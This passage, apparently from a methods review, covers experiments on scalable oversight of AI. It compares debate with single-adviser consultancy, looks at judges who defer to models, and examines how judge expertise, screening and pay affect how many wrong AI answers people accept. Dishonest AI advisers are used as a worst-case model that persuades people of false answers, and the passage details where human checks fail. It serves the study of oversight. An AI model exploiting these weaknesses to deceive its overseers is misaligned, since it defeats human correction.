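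A floor hides differences in the same way. If the material is so hard that judges still guess after seeing the support, they will score about 50% on two-option questions with every format, however much the formats differ in quality. A designer can check for both problems in a pilot by giving the study's questions to two extra groups, one with no help and one with the full material. The groups have to be separate because people who have read the passage can't unlearn it.

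### Debate against a single adviser

In Michael and colleagues' debates, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers. They wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns, with at most 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be verified quotes. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to stop or to continue, which slightly reduced their score.

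The comparison format was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The researchers assigned the adviser to the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge did not know which. The adviser had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge could see as much text per round as in a debate. Most of the human judges and arguers were experienced student debaters. In some sessions, GPT-4 argued instead.

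| Who argued | Accuracy after debate (sessions) | Accuracy after consultancy (sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154) | 74% (96) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87) | 80% (76) |

When people argued, debate was ahead by 10 points (p = 0.04). This result is fragile, because one more wrong verdict among the 154 debates would have raised p to about 0.06, and the plausible range for the true difference is about 0 to 21 points. When GPT-4 argued, debate was 2 points behind, but the plausible range is from about 14 points worse to 10 points better, so debate could still have a real advantage.

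Michael and colleagues suggest that more skilled arguers make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. With human arguers instead of GPT-4, accuracy was 6 points higher in debate and 6 points lower in consultancy. But the 12-point difference between these changes has a standard error of about 8, so chance could easily have produced it. The group of participants also changed during the study, which introduced consultancy in June 2023 and GPT-4 in July, four or five months after the first debates.

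Consultancy is an accept-or-reject task, so the measures from the previous section apply. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so judges must have accepted about 88% of the right answers. These rates give a d′ of 1.4 and a c of −0.5, a clear bias towards acceptance. When GPT-4 was the adviser, judges accepted only 13% of its wrong answers, but also only 74% of its right ones. This gives a d′ of 1.8 and a c of +0.2, a slight bias towards rejection.

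Only a small part of debate's advantage seems to come from correcting judges' tendency to believe whoever they are talking to. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, judges would have been right in about 76% of the human consultancies instead of 74%, which leaves most of debate's 10-point lead. The main difference seems to be which evidence reaches the judge. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to present that evidence.

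Khan and colleagues found a similar advantage with AI debaters. They had GPT-4 Turbo draft each argument 16 times and kept the draft that a model rated most persuasive. On 47 QuALITY questions, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts and were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. This result most likely differs from Michael and colleagues' result with GPT-4 because the debaters argued better. In the earlier study, GPT-4 often wasted its turns, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, against 3% for people. Human judges were also less accurate when Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters.

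### How often the adviser is wrong

Debate's lead depends on the adviser defending the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this proportion to represent a worst case, where training on human approval has produced a model that argues equally well for true and false answers. With this proportion, a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%, no better than guessing.

Few real advisers are wrong that often, and the share of wrong answers affects the result here, as it did for the formats Irons and colleagues compared. If the human advisers had been right on 86% of the questions and judges had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, accuracy would have been 84%, the same as after debate.

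Kenton and colleagues studied this case with model judges. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it would have given on its own, which was right on 88% of the hidden-passage questions. On those questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with the equivalent debates, which reverses the usual ranking. However, they were much worse than in debate at noticing when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues consider the 50–50 version of consultancy a weak baseline that debate ought to beat.

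The two baselines serve different purposes. Someone choosing a format for an assistant that is usually right needs to know how well people judge answers at its real error rate, while someone worried about a model that has learned to deceive needs to know how many wrong answers people accept. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are useful for both. However, an accuracy figure recalculated from them for an adviser that is usually right will be somewhat too optimistic, because an AI's own mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, where judges are also weaker, while the 50–50 assignment spreads wrong answers evenly over easy and hard ones.

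### Debate without a hidden passage

Carro, Mester and colleagues removed the hidden passage and the verified quotes in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that the public knows little about. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned them and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. Laypeople chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single adviser instead. Each person judged only one pair.

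| | Before | After | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). However, the debate group happened to start 10 points lower, and the sample is too small to distinguish the two final scores. The last two columns, calculated from the published percentages, are more informative because they allow for the different starting points. After consultancy, people abandoned 44% of their right answers and corrected 41% of their wrong ones. After debate, they abandoned only 11% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. If the debate group had started at 51% and changed their minds at the same rates, they would have finished at about 63%.

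That would still be far below the 84% and 88% in the hidden-passage studies. Verified quotes may explain part of the difference, but the questions, judges and debate lengths also changed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Carro and colleagues did not measure how well people do with full information, and they wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them, so nobody knows how close to 100% a well-informed judge could get.

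The evidence for the second half of the title, about weaker models, is thinner. The stronger model judges mostly knew the answers already. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debates and 79% after them, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. Carro and colleagues accept that such judges had little room to improve. To give them more room, they instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, and two of the five commercial models then improved significantly after debates. The small open models already had room to improve, but debate helped none of them significantly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small models than about AI judges in general.

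### Judges who answer what they know and defer on the rest

Bowman and colleagues tested whether people working with an unreliable model could answer questions better than the people or the model could alone. Participants chatted freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant about two kinds of multiple-choice question. Some came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. Others came from QuALITY, with the story on screen but only five minutes per question, which was not long enough to read the whole story.

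| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored much higher on both tasks than either unaided people or the model alone. Some features of the design make that result look better. The researchers hired five people for each task and excluded the one with the highest unaided score, because that person already did better than the model. Including the top scorers would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. The exclusion was meant to keep the model ahead of unaided people, but excluding people based on the same scores used for the baseline lowers the baseline. Screening people on separate questions would avoid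 this. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody supervising a stronger AI could expect, although their accuracy hardly improved between the first and second halves.

A more serious objection is that the gains may not have come from careful cross-examination. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on the questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The pattern was the same when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. If cross-examination had produced the gains, we might expect longer conversations to have helped. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

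Some arithmetic shows how far that strategy could go. Suppose people either know an MMLU answer or guess among the four options. An unaided score of 57.2% then means that they know about 43% of the answers. If they answer those and copy the model on the other 57%, and the model is right 57.2% of the time there too, their accuracy is:

43% + 57% × 57.2% ≈ 76%

The participants scored 75.4%. The calculation matches this score partly by luck, because the model was probably weaker on the questions that people found hard, and skilful prompting probably got better answers from it than the plain test did. But the calculation shows that a team can beat both of its members by almost 20 points without anyone checking anything.

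The transcripts do not prove that this happened. Hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the same pattern would appear even if participants checked carefully. Their notes describe checks such as asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

The evidence for checking is stronger on QuALITY. Conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy there, and participants scored 76.8%, more than the roughly 72% that the same arithmetic predicts. They could also compare the model's claims with the story. Several asked for a quotation and then searched for it, a way of catching errors that was not available on MMLU.

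The gain from deferring also shrinks as models improve. If people know a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m, answering what they know and copying the rest beats the model alone by k × (1 − m). With k at 43%, the advantage is 18 points for a model that is 57% accurate and 2 points for one that is 95% accurate. At any model accuracy, people who defer this way accept every mistake the model makes on questions they cannot answer, which are the mistakes oversight is supposed to catch.

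A study can detect this strategy if it knows which questions each judge could have answered unaided. Bowman and colleagues used different questions for the aided and unaided conditions, so we cannot tell this from their data. Carro and colleagues asked for an answer before showing the debate, which makes it possible to tell, but committing to an answer first may change how people read the support. Alternatively, researchers can have a separate group answer the same questions unaided and use their scores to sort the questions by difficulty. On the questions that people cannot answer alone, judges using the format have to be more accurate than they would be if they accepted whatever the AI says.

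## Choosing expert or novice judges

Testing experts and novices separately can show whether a format helps the novices who most need it, helps only experts who could already check the answers, or helps one group and harms the other. An average over a mixed sample can hide these differences. If a format raises novices' accuracy by 10 percentage points and lowers experts' by 10, an evenly mixed sample will show no average effect.

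People with different levels of expertise seem to need different support. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study about AI at work, participants described explanations that slowed experts down but gave trainees too little guidance.

### Who counts as an expert

For a study of formats, the most useful definition of an expert is a judge with high unaided accuracy on the study's own questions, because this shows how much a format could help. Most researchers use a proxy instead. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI. Expertise was the most common factor, appearing in 34 studies, which usually defined it as years of experience or level of training.

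A judge's job title can be a misleading sign of expertise. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the Prolific participants 71.4%, so the tutors were not an expert group by unaided accuracy. Everyone had first completed a short training module on effective praise, which may have closed any gap.

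Asking judges whether they can solve a problem can identify those who know the solution, but it may not separate those who might find it with more time from those who can't solve it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, half of them wrong. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. When shown only the answer, they judged 80.0% of answers correctly if they had said they knew the solution, 47.4% if they had said they might find it, and 46.7% if they had said they could not solve the problem.

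Sorting judges by unaided accuracy can also mislead researchers if the same answers serve as the baseline. Suppose every judge has a true accuracy of 60% and answers ten questions alone. By luck, about 37% of them will get five or fewer right, averaging 44%, and about 38% will get seven or more right, averaging 76%. If researchers label these groups "novices" and "experts" and then have both answer ten new questions using a format that has no effect, both will score about 60%. The format will seem to help novices by 16 points and harm experts by 16. As with the exclusions in the study by Bowman and colleagues, researchers can avoid this by using separate questions to sort the judges and to measure the baseline.

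### Ways to vary expertise

The simplest design recruits a group of experts and a group of novices, but the groups differ in more than knowledge. In the praise study, the tutors were 22 years old on average and the Prolific participants were 39. People recruited through different channels may also differ in motivation and trust in AI.

A crossed design controls for most differences between experts and novices other than expertise. For example, chemists and lawyers could both judge chemistry and legal answers in every format, so that each person is an expert in one field and a novice in the other. A chemist's age, patience and trust in AI stay the same whether they are judging chemistry or legal answers. If the legal questions are harder, they are harder for both groups. The drawback is that chemists are unusual novices in law because they have years of practice in weighing evidence.

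Comparing the same specialists on cases inside and outside their fields would separate expertise from other differences between people. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, some of which fell within particular subspecialties, but they analysed specialists only on cases from their own fields and general radiologists on all the cases. Their data already allow the comparison within specialists.

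Researchers can also treat expertise as a matter of degree, which avoids an arbitrary line between experts and novices. Palod and colleagues did this for each question, so one person could be knowledgeable about one problem and lost on the next. They also varied the support, with 25 people in each of five formats. These are the shares of answers that participants judged correctly:

| Participant's self-rating | Answer only | Reasons the answer is right | Reasons for and against | Summary of the AI's reasoning | Full reasoning |
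|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the solution | 80.0% | 76.9% | 61.5% | 79.2% | 63.6% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 51.8% | 61.7% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% |

In the table, explanations seem to help people who are unsure and do nothing for, or even harm, people who know the solution. But some cells in the top row probably have very small samples, since 8 right out of 13 gives 61.5%. It would take a separate test to find out whether a format's effect depends on familiarity.

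### Testing whether the groups differ

Researchers often test a format in each group separately, find a significant effect in one and none in the other, and conclude that the groups differ. That conclusion doesn't follow. Here is an invented study with 100 independent judgements in each of its four cells:

| | Answer only | With the format | Gain (points) | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
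| Novices | 55% | 70% | 15 | 6.8 | 0.03 |
| Experts | 75% | 83% | 8 | 5.7 | 0.16 |
| Difference between the gains | | | 7 | 8.9 | 0.43 |

The format has a significant effect on novices and none on experts, but the claim that it helps novices more depends on the last row. That row is the interaction test:

- interaction = novices' gain − experts' gain
- standard error = √(novices' standard error² + experts' standard error²)

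The interaction could plausibly be anywhere from about −10 to +24 points, so experts could have gained more than novices. The experiment would need about 1,260 judgements per cell, instead of 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 7-point difference.

Published differences between experts and novices can also be weakly supported. In a factory inspection task, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* found that explanations raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for experts and 6.3 points for online workers. The paper describes the online workers' gain as slightly smaller, but the 1.4-point gap is less than the standard error of that gain alone (1.7 points).

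A non-significant interaction doesn't show that the groups benefit equally. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a study of 42 physicians, found no significant interaction between seniority and AI help (p = 0.10) but reports that it may have been too small to detect one. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Some of the nine may also have been too small to detect a difference.

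The scale used to measure improvement also matters, because experts start closer to 100% accuracy. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support clearly helped junior and non-specialist doctors treating strokes. The gain for expert specialists was positive but not significant, which the paper attributes to their having less room to improve. Suppose a format raises novices from 50% to 65% and experts from 85% to 93%. Novices gain more percentage points, but experts cut their errors by more than half and novices by less than a third. Researchers should choose between percentage points and error reduction before they see the results.

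The regression for d′ and c can also include the judge's expertise. The interaction between format and expertise shows whether the format's effect on the criterion differs between experts and novices. The three-way interaction of format, expertise and x, the variable that marks an answer as right or wrong, shows whether the format's effect on sensitivity differs between them.

### Professionals checking AI answers

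Professionals can miss errors that are easy to find. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers one marked exercise each. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Each teacher also saw a suggested mark, which was always 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8, which made the suggestion harsh, or 2, which made it lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an AI.

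After a harsh suggestion, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark if the label named a colleague and 1.59 if it named an AI. That is a 14% difference. The paper reports 22%, which comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics. After a lenient suggestion, the label made no significant difference, and Goulas and colleagues confirmed with an interaction test that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

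The study's comparisons between groups of teachers are less reliable. The AI label had a significant effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not on their counterparts. The paper's summary says that deference was strongest in those groups, but the results section advises caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap. Every suggested mark was wrong, so the study also cannot measure how often teachers reject correct marks, or distinguish careful checkers from teachers who distrust every suggestion.

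Experience partly protects judges against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. With correct suggestions, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all rated about 80% of the images correctly. With wrong suggestions, their accuracy fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% respectively. A study that included only correct suggestions would have shown almost no difference between the three groups.

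In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was initially wrong and the AI was right, the physician did not adopt the AI's answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). When the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). These two error rates cover only cases in which the physician and the AI disagreed, so they are not comparable with rates calculated over all answers.

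When the AI's answer was wrong, physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no supporting citation. This suggests that citations can mislead experts, but the physicians rated the citations themselves, and those already persuaded by the answer may have rated them more generously. No group saw the answer without citations, so the study cannot show how much of the 12-point gain came from the citations.

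Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to see no AI output, a bare diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis.

| | Bare diagnosis | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
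|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy (first choice) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Right diagnoses that radiologists did not follow | 10–19% | 12–25% | 6–9% |

The AI's step-by-step reasoning may have helped physicians spot its errors compared with the ranked list, but Spitzer and colleagues conclude more broadly that it did help. Compared with the bare diagnosis, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong answers about as often and right answers somewhat more often, and the AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of the reasoning was no longer significant. They also found that the reasoning helped both generalists and specialists, but they tested the two groups separately, so the study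 does not show whether either group benefited more.

The tutoring study by Chen, Li and colleagues varied both who the judges were and what help an AI gave them. The AI labelled each example of praise as effective or not and was wrong on four of every twenty. Some versions of its output added written reasoning, highlighted phrases, or both.

| Support shown with the AI's label | Wrong labels accepted: tutors | Wrong labels accepted: Prolific | Right labels rejected: tutors | Right labels rejected: Prolific |
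|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Highlighted phrases | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Written reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Both | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Written reasoning made people accept more wrong labels and reject fewer right ones, but overall accuracy did not change significantly. With the label alone, the Prolific participants and the tutors were about equally able to tell right labels from wrong ones (d′ of about 0.4, calculated from these averages). The Prolific participants were readier to accept labels (c = −0.90, against −0.62 for the tutors), and because the AI was usually right, they were more accurate overall (74.2% against 70.3%). If each group's acceptance rates for right and wrong labels stayed the same, the tutors would be more accurate once more than about 43% of the labels were wrong.

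Chen, Li and colleagues describe the result as novices relying too much on AI and experts relying on it too little. But the two groups were equally accurate without AI, so a tutor's professional identity, age or attitude to AI explains the difference at least as well as expertise does.

Evidence about lawyers is more limited. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys research on legal AI and finds studies of invented content, errors in commercial tools, preferences between AI and human answers, and automated citation checking. None of these studies measures how often lawyers catch an AI's mistakes.

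### Can novices stand in for future experts?

Sandwiching experiments use novices to study how experts might supervise AI systems that surpass them, because both groups would have to judge answers they could not have produced themselves. Carro and colleagues recruited non-experts for their debates and argue that the cases that matter for oversight are those outside the judge's expertise.

Experts sometimes behave like novices when questions are too hard for them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams, with two AI assistants per team, on questions written to be hard for both people and AI. The teams' first answers were right only 42.6% of the time. When a team had no answer or little confidence in one, it adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time.

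But experts also know how to check answers. A mathematician can often follow a proof they could not have found, while a novice may be unable to follow it. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking a test with an AI assistant, found that experts mainly used the assistant to check their own answers and were more likely to recognise and ignore its false statements. A format that doesn't help novices, such as a formal derivation, might therefore be very useful to experts.

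Expertise can also make judges overconfident, and when it does, a study of novices would underestimate how often experts reject correct answers. In the quiz tournament, the strongest teams tended to reject good advice and the weakest to accept bad advice, although there were only nine teams. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other AI gave the correct one, the team rejected the correct answer about 60% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI's suggestion was correct (p = 0.042).

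*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game whose players have skill ratings like those in chess. In this model, oversight skill rises with general capability only in the middle range. It is flat at the bottom, where players cannot do the task at all, and at the top. A novice in the bottom range and an expert in the middle range could trail their AI systems by the same amount in general capability and still have very different chances of catching an error, so results from novices may not apply to experts.

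Researchers can test whether novices are a good substitute for experts when evaluating a particular format. They would give experts harder questions or less time, so that their unaided accuracy falls to the novices' level on easier questions, and then run the interaction test. If the format helps novices but has a clearly smaller effect on experts with the same unaided accuracy, results from novices are a poor guide to how experts will cope with stronger AI. If the effects are similar in a large enough study, novices are a more credible substitute, at least for AI systems whose errors people can still recognise.

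## Recruiting, training and paying judges

How researchers recruit, train and pay judges affects both error rates and can change which format performs better. For example, two people who know equally little about a subject may judge answers differently if one rushes through the task for a flat fee and the other is paid for each correct verdict.

### Where the judges come from

Platforms such as Prolific supply large numbers of people quickly. Recchia and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 192 people for an experiment with questions about law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, requiring an approval rate of at least 97%. People on these platforms earn more per hour if they finish quickly, and agreeing with a plausible answer is often the quickest way to finish, so they are probably more likely to accept wrong answers. In the tutoring study, people from Prolific accepted more of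 the AI's wrong labels than trained tutors did.

Freelancers and students take longer to recruit but are easier to select and train. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired freelancers through Upwork as judges. Wen and colleagues did the same for their reading task and hired computer science and engineering students to judge programs. The 75 contractors who worked for Kirchner and colleagues made nearly 16,000 judgements, over 200 each on average. People with that much practice may learn to recognise AI errors and so accept fewer wrong answers than the public would.

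The number of judges matters as well as the number of judgements. Khan and colleagues found that their 21 judges varied much more when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer than in debates. If judges' false acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 21 judges has a standard error of about 5.5 points, which can be reduced by adding judges but not by showing each judge more answers.

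Some judges in any pool may secretly ask another AI for help. Wen and colleagues disabled copying so that students could not paste programs into ChatGPT, and dismissed those whose written reasons seemed to come from it. Otherwise, the results would have partly reflected ChatGPT's judgment instead of the students'.

### Screening

Wen and colleagues gave each recruit ten practice items and dismissed those who did badly, which reduced the reading group from 45 to 35 and the programming group from 20 to 10. In the reading group, they particularly removed people who agreed blindly with the model. Removing them lowers the measured false acceptance rate and slightly raises the false rejection rate, because someone who accepts everything never rejects a right answer.

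Screening can also enlarge a difference between conditions. The 35 remaining judges accepted 46.7% of wrong answers from the model before training and 70.2% after it, a gap of 23.5 points. If all ten dismissed judges had accepted every answer, the rates for the full group would have been 58.5% and 76.8%, a gap of 18.3 points. This is an extreme case, since some of the ten had other faults, but it shows that the choice of judges can change the size of an effect by about a fifth.

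Parrish and colleagues kept the best 16 of 32 judges after a pilot. Written arguments did not help those 16 answer more accurately. The weaker half might have gained more from the arguments, or been misled more often, and the experiment cannot show which.

Khan and colleagues chose judges who agreed with one another and gave good explanations. Agreement is a risky criterion, because judges who all fall for the same persuasive error also agree. Screening judges on questions with known answers that are not used in the main study avoids that problem.

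### Instructions and practice items

Small details in the instructions can make judges more or less willing to accept a solution. Kirchner and colleagues told their contractors to be lenient about language, which should reduce false rejections of clumsy but correct solutions. They also told anyone who ran out of time to guess from what they had read. A judge who has found no error in the first half of a solution will probably press True, which increases false acceptances of solutions that go wrong near the end. The instructions did not mention that about half the solutions were wrong.

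Practice items teach judges how often to expect errors. Suppose half the practice answers are wrong but only 10% of the answers in the main study are. For judges with a d′ of 2, the most accurate threshold moves from a c of 0 in practice to about −1.1 in the study. Judges who keep the practice threshold will reject 16% of right answers, compared with 2% at the better threshold. If errors are rarer in practice than in the study, judges will accept too many wrong answers. The practice items should therefore have the same error share as the study, or the instructions should state the study's error share.

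### Flat fees and bonuses

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how researchers pay participants in studies of AI-assisted decisions, found three types of bonus: for performance, for completing the task, and at random. Only performance bonuses pay participants more for being accurate.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a simple model to show why this matters. A judge can accept the AI's answer or work out their own, which takes effort. Let γ be the reward for a correct final answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of the effort in money. Someone who cares only about money accepts the AI's answer when:

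AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose the reward is 6p, there is no penalty, and the effort feels like a cost of 1p. A person who would be right 80% of the time alone will accept advice from an AI that is right only 63% of the time. With a flat fee, γ and β are both zero, so judges gain nothing by checking. The model exaggerates this effect because most people also care about doing a task properly, but it predicts that low pay leads to false acceptance.

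Under this model, high pay can also hide a format's advantage. A format that makes checking easier reduces λ. If it halves λ from 1p to 0.5p, the judge's threshold for accepting the AI moves by 8 points when the reward is 6p, but by less than 1 point when the reward is 60p. A study with generous bonuses could therefore miss a difference between formats that matters a good deal to ordinary users, who aren't paid to check.

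### Paying for honest confidence

Wen and colleagues paid reading judges $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programming judges also stated their confidence, and their pay depended on it:

| Judge's response | Wen and colleagues' payment | Payment under a quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100% confident | $9 | $9.00 |
| Correct, 75% confident | $4 | $8.50 |
| Unsure (50%) | $2 | $7.00 |
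| Wrong, 75% confident | $2 | $4.50 |
| Wrong, 100% confident | $1 | $1.00 |

A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which people expect to earn the most by stating their true confidence. The quadratic rule in the last column, for example, pays 9 − 8 × (1 − r)² dollars, where r is the probability the judge gave to the correct verdict.

Wen and colleagues say that their scheme is not a proper scoring rule. If p is the judge's true chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence earns 1 + 8p dollars on average, claiming 75% earns 2 + 2p, and "unsure" earns 2. Claiming certainty therefore pays best whenever p is above one sixth, and p is never below one half for a judge who picks the likelier verdict. This table shows the expected payments, with the best choice under each scheme in bold:

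| True chance of being right | Wen: 100% | Wen: 75% | Wen: unsure | Quadratic: 100% | Quadratic: 75% | Quadratic: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **$5.00** | $3.00 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $6.50 | **$7.00** |
| 60% | **$5.80** | $3.20 | $2.00 | $5.80 | $6.90 | **$7.00** |
| 75% | **$7.00** | $3.50 | $2.00 | $7.00 | **$7.50** | $7.00 |
| 95% | **$8.60** | $3.90 | $2.00 | **$8.60** | $8.30 | $7.00 |

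Under Wen and colleagues' scheme, a judge who has no idea earns $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting ignorance. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" responses, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. The payments would also make an ROC curve calculated from those ratings unreliable. However, the judges often chose 75%, so they did not always try to maximize their pay.

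The quadratic rule has a weakness too, because it pays little extra for careful work. A judge who always answers "unsure" earns $7 without reading anything, and becoming 95% sure adds only $1.60, compared with $3.60 under Wen and colleagues' scheme. Widening the gap by paying $9 for a certain, correct verdict and only $2 for "unsure" would mean fining judges $19 for a certain error. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that rules chosen only for their mathematical properties often give feedback that forecasters find unintuitive. A simpler option is to pay only for correct verdicts, which rewards judges for choosing the likelier one, and to ask for their confidence without paying for it. Michael and colleagues instead used a proper scoring rule to award points, ranked judges on a leaderboard and asked them to maximise their average score.

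How a study treats "unsure" also affects its error rates. Wen and colleagues counted it as a rejection. Suppose judges accept 20% of wrong answers, reject 40% and are undecided about 40%. If they say "unsure" when undecided, the false acceptance rate is 20%. If the payment leads them to guess instead, and they split evenly, the rate is 40%. Guessing also reduces false rejections, because some guesses about right answers will be acceptances.

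Parrish and colleagues changed the payment during their study, and the apparent effect of the format changed with it. At first, it paid to abstain unless at least 60% sure, and later unless at least 75% sure. These are the results after the first round of arguments:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% scheme, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| 60% scheme, with arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
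| 75% scheme, no arguments | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| 75% scheme, with arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |

With arguments, the share of wrong answers was 3.3 points higher under the first pay scheme and 0.4 points lower under the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the judges had more practice when the second scheme began, so the change in pay may not explain the different results. Even so, a study that used only the first scheme would have made the arguments look slightly harmful.

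### Whether paying for accuracy makes people check

The largest recent test is by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They recruited people through Prolific to answer six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could see advice from an AI that was almost always wrong. In three of the five experiments, a random half of the participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The rest had no money at stake beyond the fixed fee. These are the shares of questions answered correctly:

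| | No AI, fixed fee | No AI, accuracy pay | AI, fixed fee | AI, accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request (812 people) | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the payment (843) | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Advice always shown, with reminders (853) | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Paying for accuracy raised the scores of people with AI advice by 5 to 7 points, but they still scored far below people without it. It also made them ask for advice slightly less often, 4.9 times out of six, down from 5.4, in one experiment and 4.5, down from 5.3, in another. In the last experiment, people with advice and accuracy pay left only 7% of the questions blank and got 79% wrong. At those rates, they lost about 39 cents each and would have done better to leave every question blank.

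The experiment does not show that the pay made people check. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up, and the gain could have come from people trusting their own memory more. The AI was also nearly always wrong, so a bonus that made people distrust all advice would have produced much the same result.

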